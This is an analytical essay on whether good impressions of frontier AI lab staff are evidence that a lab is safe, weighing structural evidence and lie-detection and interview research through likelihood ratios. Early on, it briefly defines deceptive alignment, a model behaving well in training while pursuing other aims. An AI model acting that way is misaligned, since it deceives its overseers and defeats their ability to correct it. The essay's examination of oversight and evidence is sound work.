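# How much weight personal impressions of AI lab staff deserve as evidence of safety

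## What an impression of lab staff is meant to show

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Outsiders see little of how these companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, but many meet the people who work there. Journalists interview staff, researchers have friends among them, and job applicants talk to them at length. A personal impression is a judgment of someone's honesty, care or competence that comes from meeting, talking to or knowing them. People who form a good impression of lab staff often treat it as evidence that the company is safe, in the sense that its AI systems will not do catastrophic harm. The strength of that evidence matters to anyone deciding whether to work for, fund or regulate a frontier lab.

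Soon after Google announced a $300 million deal with Anthropic on 3 February 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*), two people close to the field disagreed about the company on the discussion forum LessWrong. A security engineer was thinking of applying there, and a critic argued against it. The critic wrote that most of the staff were simply good engineers and would not gladly stop work if the leadership thought the company was getting too close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). The critic had also heard that the engineering leadership would not worry much if its models showed signs of deception.

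Evan Hubinger, then new at Anthropic and now head of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, replied that, from his dealings with the engineers so far, he thought the vast majority were alert to the risk of human extinction. He guessed that they would be happy to stop if the leadership said so. He was more certain about the leaders, having talked to them about deception. He called the rumour "definitely false" and said that Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei would be quite concerned to find deceptive alignment, which is when a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Hubinger persuaded the critic in a private exchange to add a correction, which said that the leadership had probably become more concerned about deceptive models over the previous 18 months.

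Oliver Habryka had taken the opposite view shortly before. Habryka runs Lightcone, which kept an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, and on 26 January 2023 he told the office's users why he was closing it. His office chat messages later appeared on LessWrong in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). As he saw it, Anthropic planned to be the good guys, earn a seat at the table through research on more capable models, and then be more careful than everyone else. He did not think such a plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he could only marginally distinguish their moral character from that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in fraud two months earlier. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was one more player in an arms race. He had reason to feel the comparison keenly, since Lightcone had taken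 money from FTX's charitable fund in 2022, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Three links

The step from "these people impressed me" to "this company is safe" feels like one thought. It contains three claims:

1. The impression is accurate: the people really are sincere and careful.
2. Sincere and careful staff make the company act safely.
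3. The company's safe conduct makes its AI systems safe.

If any of these fails, the impression no longer supports the conclusion, and the observer is left with whatever they had reason to believe before the meeting. The failure is not evidence that the company is dangerous.

An impression of staff is most obviously wrong when the observer misreads someone. But an observer who reads everyone correctly may still meet an unrepresentative sample, because a company chooses who talks to visitors, and visitors mostly meet people who share their interests. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that July, the reporter Kevin Roose found dread a dominant theme of conversations at Anthropic, and compared himself to a food writer meeting kitchen staff who would talk only about food poisoning. How well his impression describes the rest of the company depends on how he came to talk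 to those people. Impressions also go out of date. Hubinger's critic said of the engineers that if a company doubles in size every year or two, most of its staff will soon be people the original witness never met.

People tend to infer too much about lab staff's conduct from their sincerity. Sincere people mean what they say when they say it, but they may be mistaken or unable to act on it. An engineer can sincerely want a model to be safe but lack the skill to interpret a test that would have shown a problem. A skilled engineer can run the test well and still be wrong about what a good result implies for a more capable model. And the chief executive can overrule a memo from an engineer who is sincere, skilled and right.

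Hubinger guessed that the engineers would stop *if the leadership said stop*. If he is right, their conscience removes an obstacle to a pause, but the leadership has the power to call one, so a visitor who has met only engineers has learned little about whether that would happen. The critic repeated a third-hand story that illustrates the same problem, though it is weak evidence about Anthropic. Someone working on scaling up the models said that Amodei's plan was good and, when asked what the plan was, said they just trusted him to do the right thing when the time came. If staff reason like this, an outsider who trusts them is relying on Amodei, whom the outsider may never have met.

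The critic also proposed replacing the general impression with a more precise measure, an anonymous survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. They would rate from one to ten how likely they would be to stop building large language models for two years on full salary if Amodei asked them to and the alternative was dismissal. A second version of the question would have them suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI both looked one to three years from artificial general intelligence. The survey would reach people whom no visitor meets, but like the general impression, it would measure readiness to follow an instruction to stop, not whether anyone would give that instruction.

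A company can take every precaution its staff think necessary and still build a dangerous system, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this problem when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He saw no adequate plan at Anthropic or anywhere else for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The best plan he could work out after much of a year's thought was to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. He granted that Anthropic's leaders and employees had good intentions, but thought that everyone who joined should still face the serious chance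 that the company would play a part in a catastrophe.

### Structural evidence

The main alternative to a personal impression is structural evidence, which is evidence about what constrains or rewards a company's conduct. It concerns who can overrule whom, who checks the work, and who earns money from what. Three examples from Anthropic show how varied it can be.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint members of the company's board. Whether those directors could and would remove a chief executive over a safety lapse depends on the company's governance structure, not on the chief executive's charm.

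Outside checking also provides structural evidence. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic has pointed to it as a possible third-party evaluator. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that sceptics in the industry object to a long list of financial and personal ties between the two. The existence of an outside evaluator counts in the company's favour, while its ties to the company count against it.

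The last example is the financial conflict of interest among staff who hold equity, since they stand to lose money if the company chooses caution over sales. Olson wrote in September 2026 that many expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion in a share offering that would value it at $2 trillion. Carlsmith observed that the conflict is sharpest for the leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. In the discussion under his post, an Anthropic employee said that holding equity had hardly any effect on their own decisions. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that sways them. The employee conceded the risk but maintained that their own confidence was justified, and added that readers who knew them only from their writing had no reason to share it. An outsider can confirm that someone holds shares, but has to trust that person's account of how little the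 shares affect their judgment.

### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

To compare such different kinds of evidence one needs a common measure, and probability theory has a simple one. Take a crate of melons in which one in five is ripe. Before anyone touches a melon, the odds that it is ripe are 1 to 4. These are the prior odds, and they come from the base rate, which is how common ripeness is in the crate. Now suppose that a ripe melon sounds hollow nine times in ten when a shopper taps it, and an unripe one three times in ten. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The odds after the tap, the posterior odds, follow by multiplication:

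posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 equal a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The hollow sound more than doubled the chance of ripeness, but the melon is still more likely unripe than ripe.

People tend to leave out the figure for unripe melons. If those also sounded hollow nine times in ten, the ratio would be 1 and tapping would be worthless. With a frontier lab, people tend to neglect how often visitors would come away with a good impression of the staff *if the company were unsafe*. Habryka's remark about FTX amounts to an answer, because if someone can barely tell two sets of leaders apart when one set ran a fraud, their impressions have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

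The same reasoning limits how much skill at reading people can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of safe companies and 60% of unsafe ones have sincere staff. For an observer who never misjudged sincerity, finding the staff sincere would give a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in favour of safety. An observer who sometimes misjudged it would get a lower ratio, unless the meeting also revealed something besides sincerity.

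### Where people disagree

Those who regard impressions as useful inside knowledge can argue that little of what matters is published. The security engineer in the LessWrong thread had no contacts around Anthropic and was relying on things like a few approving tweets, the identity of the funders and the news of who had joined. A colleague's report that the leaders take a specific danger seriously is more informative than these, and it replaced a false rumour. Impressions may also help rank companies even when they cannot show that any one of them is safe. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety, and he said that his choice carried some signal. Impressions are harder to rely on once they are passed to outsiders. Hubinger has written elsewhere that he thinks Anthropic is very good,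 but that he works there and readers should take this as they will. Carlsmith worried that hiring people like him would promote "wrongful amounts of trust" in the company.

Habryka thinks an observer can learn almost nothing from a person's good intentions. In the discussion of Lightcone's money, he called it quite plausible that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had meant well, but thought this should make little difference to how others dealt with him. Everyone he had come across in his own circles who had done harm had a compelling inner story about why it was fine. He quoted an essay by Nate Soares, *Enemies vs. Malefactors*, which describes well-meaning people who drift towards whatever the incentives reward without ever being consciously malicious. If Habryka is right, people who do harm seem sincere about as often as people who do not, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.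 His evidence is his own experience of one community, with no count of cases. It also concerns only intentions, so meetings might still reveal something about care or competence. Habryka allowed that a person's intentions may help to predict the details of what they do.

The middle view is that impressions count, but only as far as the structure around a person lets character affect the outcome. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, put this view plainly on 25 May 2026 in Vatican City, at the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In the *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), he said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitics, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed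 that many of his colleagues sincerely meant to do right, but said that the incentives would always influence them. He concluded that the labs need informed critics who are outside those incentives and will say when the labs are failing.

Olah thus largely accepts that impressions reveal character, but he doubts that character reliably determines conduct. He did not say how strong the influence on conduct is, so his address cannot settle how much to discount an impression because of it. His candour is also limited evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company published the speech on its own website as part of an effort to widen the conversation about AI, and a less careful company could have sent an equally thoughtful speaker. Critics of the industry sometimes grant its staff as much sincerity as Olah does. When Amodei proposed new AI regulation in September 2026, Olson quoted the investor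 Gavin Baker as saying that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business.

On this view, impressions of some people at a company are better evidence than impressions of others. An observer can infer a fair amount about what the company will do from a good impression of someone who can halt a release and would lose little by halting it, but much less from an equally good impression of an engineer who has no say in the release and holds very valuable shares.

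## Experiments on telling liars from honest people

Someone who meets the staff of a frontier lab and decides they are sincere has made a kind of judgment that psychologists have studied in experiments since at least 1941. In the standard experiment, researchers ask some people (senders) to make true and false statements, for instance about their opinions or an event they witnessed. Other people (judges) watch, hear or read the statements and call each one a truth or a lie. The judges do not know the senders and cannot check anything. The researchers know which statements were lies, so they can count how often the judges are right. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing at random would score about 50%.

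Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents on such experiments, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, which typically lasted just under a minute. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. The gap comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than not.

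Average scores in individual samples ran from 31% to 73%, but the extremes came mostly from studies with few judgments, where luck matters most. After allowing for luck, Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy differed between studies by a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. Judges who saw silent video did hardly better than chance, and those who could hear the sender scored 53% or 54%. Seeing the sender beforehand raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%.

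Accuracy also stayed within a few points of 50% when researchers studied high-stakes lies, including lies told by murderers. Those studies address critics' long-standing objection that students who tell harmless lies for an experimenter have no reason to give themselves away. People with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive whether they were lying or telling the truth.

### From accuracy to a likelihood ratio

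These percentages give the likelihood ratio of an impression of honesty. Judges believed 61% of true statements. They caught 47% of lies, so they believed the other 53%. The ratio for "seems honest" is therefore

0.61 / 0.53 ≈ 1.15

in favour of the statement being true. Judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so "seems deceptive" has a ratio of

0.47 / 0.39 ≈ 1.2

in favour of a lie. An observer who started at even odds and then found the speaker honest should move from 50% to between 53% and 54%. The hollow sound of a melon, in the example with the crate, had a ratio of 3.

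A lab visitor usually talks to the staff instead of watching a recording. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who talked with the person they were judging called 65% of statements true and were right 52% of the time. If half of those statements were lies, the judges believed about 68% of truths and 63% of lies, a ratio of only 1.07. That estimate is rough because few samples tested this arrangement. When researchers compared conversation partners directly with onlookers, the partners were more trusting but no less accurate. Conversation does not seem to help people detect lies, but there is little evidence that it hurts.

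Bond and DePaulo did not consider the judges' ability trivial. Truths appeared more honest than lies, and the difference, measured against the spread among judges, was larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. Over thousands of judgments, people demonstrably do better than chance. But a lab visitor has to judge a few particular people, so the size of the ratio matters more than the certainty that it exceeds 1.

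### Experts, confidence and weak cues

Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts and non-experts judged the same statements. The experts, who included police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and job interviewers, did no better than the non-experts. Across the literature as a whole, experts were slightly more suspicious. These findings are relevant to visitors such as investors and journalists, who have reason to think they are better judges than students because they interview people for a living.

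Observers also cannot rely on how sure they feel. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of .04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Confidence did rise with the tendency to believe people, and judges felt surer of their judgments of people they were close to. This matters for testimony from friends of lab staff, who often offer their own certainty as a reason to trust the staff. According to Vrij (2004), there is no real support for the idea that people detect the lies of friends or lovers more easily than those of strangers.

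One explanation for such poor results is that judges look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes. Another is that liars give few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations with a lens model, which compares the cues people use in a judgment with the cues that track the truth. They correlated 66 behaviours with judges' verdicts across 153 samples. Eye contact had little to do with the verdicts (a correlation of −.15), despite what people say about it. Judges were much more likely to think someone deceptive if the person seemed incompetent (.59) or ambivalent (.49). Hartwig and Bond found that these cues overlapped substantially with the behaviours that accompany real lies, so judges mostly use reasonable cues, but the cues are weak.

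The association with incompetence matters for visits to labs because frontier labs hire very able people, many of whom explain their work fluently. If observers partly read fluency and competence as honesty, these staff will seem honest largely regardless of whether they are.

In principle, though, behaviour contains more information than judges extract from it. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, analysed 144 samples in which researchers had scored several behaviours and used a statistical formula to predict who was lying. They estimated that such formulas would classify 68% of new statements correctly. If the formula is equally accurate on truths and lies, its verdict of "honest" has a likelihood ratio of 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, compared with 1.15 for the judges. Accuracy was much the same for students and non-students, and for trivial lies and lies told in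 criminal investigations.

A visitor cannot apply such a formula in conversation, however, because building one requires many statements made in similar circumstances, and researchers must already know which of them were lies. The 68% may also be too high. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) cites simulations of the research on individual cues, which showed that even a slight preference among journals for positive results would produce the current published findings if none of the cues helped people spot a lie.

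A simpler method may provide part of the advantage. In nine studies, Löwy, Appiah, Meijer and their colleagues (2023) had people judge handwritten statements, transcripts, videotaped interviews and live interviews. Participants who followed their intuition performed at chance, but those told to consider only how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. This rule would be hard to apply at a frontier lab, because an honest engineer who isn't allowed to discuss unreleased models will give few details about them, while a practised spokesperson can give many about whatever the company has decided to publicise.

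### Truth-default theory and the even mix

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks that truth bias is mostly a sensible habit. He explains in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion, which can be an apparent motive to lie, odd behaviour, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. Usually listeners don't even consider that they might be hearing a lie. Communication could not work otherwise. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, believing them is usually correct, but a liar who triggers no suspicion will succeed.

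Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, describe a rival to the view that belief is automatic. In this account, by Chris Street, people who lack telling evidence about a statement make an informed guess from what they know about people in general. On either account, much of a listener's belief predates the conversation. A visitor who reports that the staff "seemed honest" may be reporting mainly that nothing made them suspicious. If the visitor already assumed that most people are honest, treating the impression as strong new evidence would count that assumption twice.

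The theory also exposes an oddity in the experiments. Of the 384 samples of judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 judged equal numbers of truths and lies, whereas everyday conversation contains far fewer lies than truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined the collection from the standpoint of truth-default theory and focused on what this even mix implies. The veracity effect in its title is the finding that judges do better on truths than on lies. Because of it, overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true:

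accuracy = share of truths × 0.61 + share of lies × 0.47

Judges score 54% when half the statements are true. If nine in ten were true, they would score about 60% without being any better at telling truths from lies, and a judge who believed everyone would score 90%.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on the mix in this way, as long as judges still believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies. But the mix does affect how often each verdict is right. Suppose again that nine statements in ten are true. An impression of honesty then raises the probability of truth from 90% to about 91%. An impression of deceit raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 12%, so roughly seven of every eight statements that the judge calls lies are true.

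Outside experiments, people probably believe more than 61% of the truths they hear, since nobody has told them to watch for lies. This makes seeming honest weaker evidence of honesty. Bond and DePaulo put the gap in apparent honesty between truths and lies at 0.24 standard deviations. If apparent honesty follows a bell curve of the same width for both, a trusting visitor who believes 95% of truths will also believe about 92% of lies. The ratio for "seems honest" then falls to 0.95 / 0.92, or about 1.03. Doubt becomes more informative, because the visitor doubts 8% of lies and 5% of truths, a ratio of 1.6. So when a normally trusting person leaves an AI lab uneasy, the unease is better evidence than a pleasant impression, though it is still weak.

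### What good questions can do

Levine and other researchers have obtained far better results by changing what the interviewer asks. They mainly use a cheating game, which the National Communication Association has described on its website. A student plays a trivia game of ten very hard questions for cash with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. Partway through, the experimenter pretends there is an emergency and leaves the room, with the answers in a folder within easy reach. The partner suggests cheating but backs off if the student refuses. Unlike the senders in most experiments, the students decide for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it.

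In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues had an expert interrogator question 33 students after the game. The expert identified every cheater and every honest player. When 136 other students watched the tapes, they were right 79% of the time, compared with the usual 54%. Five more experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them.

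Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, described the first expert's interviews, which lasted about four minutes. The expert asked the students how they had known their correct answers, how someone might have cheated, and what they thought their partner would say in the next interview. The expert also threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money would not be so bad.

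Confessions explain much of the success. Only four of the first 33 students had cheated, and all four confessed. An interviewer who called everyone honest would have been right 88% of the time. The second study is a better test because cheating occurred in 40 of its 89 cases. Cheaters confessed in 34 of those 40 cases, and nobody confessed falsely. An interviewer who believed everyone who did not confess would have been right 83 times, or 93% of the time. The experts were right 87 times, so they were mainly skilled at getting people to confess, and their judgments of people who did not confess added only about four correct answers.

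Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015), in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*, rejected the results as proof of expertise. According to Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, they objected that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair replied that high accuracy is possible when an interviewer can encourage honest admissions and when what people say is informative in its context, and that these conditions are common outside experiments. Their argument is persuasive for police work, where a suspect either did or did not do a particular thing. It is less persuasive for a visit to an AI lab, where the visitor cannot threaten an investigation and often has no particular misdeed in mind.

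Questions can also make judges less accurate. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six studies in which judges saw interviews with subtly different questions. With useful questions, both students and experienced judges were more than 70% accurate. Other questions pushed federal investigators, but not students, below chance. In the last study, which compared three sets of questions, accuracy ranged from 32%, well below chance, to 73%. One reason, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), is that bad questions make honest people nervous and uncertain, which observers mistake for lying.

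Levine later repeated the work with 81 South Korean students, who watched English-language interviews with Americans. In *Deception detection and question effects* (2023), Levine reported accuracy of around 30% with the worst questions and up to 65% with the best. The effect of questions was again large, though the highest accuracy was lower than in the earlier work. But Levine's *Active Deception Detection* notes that merely interacting with someone or asking questions gives results similar to passive observation.

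Knowing the situation also helps. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments by Pete Blair and others, in which judges who saw only a sender's behaviour were right 57% of the time, and those who also had background information were right 75% of the time. They also report an experiment by Charles Bond and others in which some judges knew what incentives the senders had to lie or tell the truth. Judges who only watched the senders scored 51%, those who also knew the incentives scored 76%, and those who knew the incentives but never saw the senders scored 97%.

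The table converts these results into likelihood ratios. The ratios in every row after the first are approximate because they were calculated by assuming that judges were right equally often about truths and lies.

| What the verdict rested on | Correct | Ratio for "seems honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Brief observation (Bond and DePaulo) | 54% | 1.15 |
| A formula combining several cues (Hartwig and Bond) | 68% | 2.1 |
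| Interviews with the least useful questions (Levine and colleagues) | 32% | 0.5 |
| Interviews with the most useful questions (Levine and colleagues) | 73% | 2.7 |
| Behaviour plus background information (Sánchez and colleagues) | 75% | 3 |
| Incentives alone (Sánchez and colleagues) | 97% | 32 |

The result for incentives favours structural evidence less decisively than it seems to. Seeing a person made judges less accurate than they would have been with only the facts about that person's motives, but those facts could give a score of 97% only because the incentives almost determined who would lie. At a frontier lab, most employees with equity have a similar financial reason to speak well of the company. An outsider who knows this should trust their praise less, but cannot use it to tell which of them are misleading people.

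### How people discover real lies

In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and others asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. According to Sánchez and colleagues, the students rarely said they had detected it from the liar's behaviour. Most had learned the truth from other people, from physical evidence, from something they already knew that contradicted the lie, or from a confession. They had often found out hours, weeks or months after the lie, even though most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives. When researchers combined four studies of this kind, 82% of the clues that people reported were things other than the liar's behaviour, and 17% were behaviour. A later study did not find the same pattern.

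Memories of this kind can mislead, because people remember the document that proved a lie better than the hesitation that first made them look for it. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero tried to correct for this by asking people, over ten weeks, to fill in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie and to list every method they had tried. People who became suspicious studied the other person's behaviour, but information from elsewhere was more useful. Many lies came to light when the person deceived had not been suspicious.

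Surveys of this kind also have an unavoidable selection effect, because people can report only the lies they discovered. If some liars deceive others for years, the data include neither their methods nor the impressions they made. The studies therefore show how people discover lies, but not what share of lies they discover.

For someone assessing a lab, the delay matters most. A visitor forms an impression in an afternoon, but evidence against a false statement may take months to appear, in a leaked memo or a former employee's account.

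### What carries over to a visit to a lab

Most visits resemble the conditions in which judges do badly. The visitor has just met the staff, cannot check what they say during the conversation and has no particular reason to suspect them. Meeting in person may add little, because Bond and DePaulo's comparison of experiments found that judges who read a transcript distinguished truths from lies about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker. Someone who reads the full transcript of an interview with a chief executive can therefore probably judge its truthfulness about as well as someone who was in the room.

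Listening to someone for longer helps less than it would if each statement gave fresh evidence. Ten independent impressions with a ratio of 1.15 each would multiply to about 4, but impressions of one person are not independent. Levine (2022) argues in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* that many people have a manner that does not match their honesty. A confident, friendly extrovert may look sincere while lying, and an honest person may always look shifty. A visitor misled by a speaker's charm on the first statement will probably be misled by it on the tenth.

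Levine recommends ignoring people's manner and investigating before interviewing them. Brennen and Magnussen similarly advise police to let people tell their story freely and to introduce independent evidence late and gradually, so that any contradiction becomes plain. Social Science Space reports 85% accuracy for the related tactic of withholding evidence to see whether a suspect contradicts it. A visitor to a lab could read the company's published account of how it tested a model, ask an engineer which people had the power to delay the release, and then ask someone on another team the same question. If the answers conflicted, other people could examine that evidence without having met either employee.

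The experiments may underestimate visitors' ability to judge honesty in one respect. Researchers tell senders when to lie, so even people who hate lying do it. In ordinary life, some people lie much more than others. Bond and DePaulo acknowledged this problem and suggested that observers might be able to detect a person's general tendency to lie. The standard experiment cannot measure that ability, and research on hiring interviews and on longer acquaintance is a better guide to it.

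The experiments also overstate how well visitors can judge a lab, because they pose a much easier problem. Every lie in them is a statement that the sender knows to be false. Hartwig and Bond define deception as an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver "considers to be false". But lab staff can be sincerely wrong about much of what outsiders want to know, such as whether a safety test is adequate.

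Suppose two researchers each believe that their company's test would reveal a dangerous model, and only one of them is right. Because neither is lying, judges who would believe 61% of such statements from the researcher who is right have no reason to believe fewer from the one who is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.61 / 0.61, or 1, and it would still be 1 for an observer who could detect every lie.

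## Studies of interviews and longer acquaintance

Lie-detection experiments test whether people can tell if a statement is true, but a visitor to a frontier lab also wants to know what the staff will do later, perhaps years later, when caution has greater downsides. Research on hiring and admissions is closer to this problem because interviewers form an impression of a whole person, which researchers can compare with what the person went on to do.

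In 1979 the Texas legislature required a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had to take people it had already rejected largely because of how they came across in unstructured interviews, which are free conversations with no fixed questions or scoring. After medical training and one further year, these students did not differ meaningfully from the school's first choices in drop-out rates, academic results, clinical performance or honours. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes this case and reports three new experiments on why people still trust such interviews.

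### Interviews with random answers

In the first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's average from earlier semesters, and the researchers told them that this figure alone was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most also predicted the grades of another student they had not interviewed, using only background facts.

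One group of interviewers could ask anything they liked. Another could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and received honest replies. A third group had the same restriction, but halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a code. If the last two words of a question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, the interviewee said yes, and otherwise no. The answer to "Do you often skip lectures?" would be no, because *s* and *l* come from different halves.

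The researchers' interviewees had worried that interviewers would notice the random answers, but none of the random interviews broke down. Interviewers who got random answers agreed slightly more than the others that they could infer a lot about the person (2.85 on a four-point scale, against 2.72 and 2.80 in the other two groups), though the differences could easily be due to chance.

The predictions were less accurate after an interview. Their validity, the correlation between a prediction and the later outcome, is measured on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was .31 for predictions made after an interview and .61 for those made without one. Using the student's earlier average alone as the prediction would have given a validity of .65.

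Dana and colleagues explain these results by two mechanisms, dilution and sensemaking. Dilution is the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the influence of good information. The interviewers knew the earlier grades but relied on them less than they should have, because they also had 20 minutes of other material to consider. Sensemaking is people's ability to fit almost anything they hear into a coherent story. The researchers knew of a job applicant who arrived 25 minutes late and impressed the panel with her composure. She was calm because she had the wrong time and thought she was early. Nobody on the panel asked anything that would have revealed this, and they could have taken the same calm for arrogance.

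Sensemaking could affect a visitor to an AI lab. If an engineer admits to being worried about the next model, the visitor may think the engineer is candid, and if the engineer isn't worried, the visitor may think the problem is under control. A visitor who would be reassured by either answer learns nothing from hearing one of them.

The evidence for dilution is weaker than the evidence for sensemaking. The first experiment had only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two semesters, so its results rest on seven semester averages. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other interviewees. Their predictions had a validity of .28 with an interview and .26 without, which was not a significant difference. Earlier grades also predicted less well than in the first experiment, with a validity of .37. When the researchers combined the two experiments, interviews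 still reduced accuracy.

The researchers then told these students that half the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. The students recognised 29 of the 32 honest interviews but mistook 19 of the 32 random ones for honest ones. A student's impression that the answers were real therefore had a likelihood ratio of 29/19, or about 1.5, even though the random answers contained no information about the person. In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students said that when predicting grades they would rather have a random interview than no interview.

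Dilution does more harm when the observer has other good evidence. The students had an excellent predictor available, but nobody has one as good for how a lab will behave in a crisis, so an impression of its staff has less to dilute. Still, a visitor who has studied which promises a lab kept has useful evidence, and may give it too little weight after a pleasant dinner with the staff.

Experienced professionals seem to share this faith in interviews. Dana and colleagues cite research suggesting that human resource executives trust unstructured interviews more than other screening methods, even when they know the evidence favours more structured methods. Academics choosing graduate students or new colleagues may also let a 20-minute informal chat override test scores, grades or a publication record.

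### What structure adds to an interview

Across many studies, unstructured interviews have an average validity of .19 for predicting job performance, and structured interviews .42. The standard estimates from 1998 were .38 and .51. The newer figures come from a 2022 re-analysis, which *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains for practitioners.

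The older figures were too high because of a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people who interview well, researchers can observe job performance only among good interviewees, and this narrow range of scores makes the interview look less useful than it is. Earlier reviewers corrected for this as though it were severe in every study. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees. Employers had rarely used the test being studied to hire them, so the range of scores was usually not much narrower than normal.

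Squaring an interview's validity gives the share of the variation in performance that it accounts for. This is about 4% for an unstructured interview (.19² = .036) and about 18% for a structured one (.42² = .176). If impressions and performance both follow bell curves, someone who makes an above-average impression in an unstructured interview has a 56% chance of being an above-average performer, up from 50% before the interview. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.3. For a structured interview, the chance is 64% and the ratio is about 1.8.

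Validity varies widely around these averages from one workplace to another. Sackett and colleagues estimate that unstructured interviews are useless or slightly misleading in about one setting in ten. They also estimate that in a similar share of settings, structured interviews have a validity below .18, which is no better than that of a typical unstructured interview.

In a structured interview, the interviewer decides on the questions beforehand, asks everyone the same ones and scores the answers on a fixed scale. This makes people easier to compare and leaves the interviewer less freedom to steer the conversation towards confirming a first impression. Interviewers also tend to ask about the job itself, often about a time when the applicant dealt with a particular problem. Sackett and colleagues found that methods designed around a specific job, such as structured interviews and tests of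 job knowledge, generally predict performance better than measures of broad traits such as personality.

A visitor could borrow some of this by asking staff at several labs to describe the last time someone tried to delay a model, and what happened to that person. The visitor would learn more from the answers than from asking whether staff care about safety, but would still face the problem of the narrow range. Everyone they meet at a lab has probably already impressed that lab's interviewers, so the staff will differ less in the impressions they make than people in general do, and those differences will predict less.

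### Predicting who will cooperate

Better evidence for trusting impressions comes from experiments in which people can profit from betraying trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The economist Robert Frank argued that opportunists look and behave differently from trustworthy people because the emotions that make people trustworthy are hard to fake.

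Frank tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour. The students knew that the game would follow and could make promises about it. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. If both students in a pair cooperated, they earned $2 each, and if both defected, they earned $1 each. If only one defected, that student earned $3 and the other nothing. The predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than the researchers estimated they would be by chance.

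Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to that estimate. Suppose that three in four players cooperate, and that a judge predicts cooperation three times in four, entirely at random. The judge will be right

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. A judge who predicted cooperation from everyone would be right 75% of the time with no more insight. Belot and colleagues point out that, measured against this simple rule, the judges in the 1993 experiment did no better than chance.

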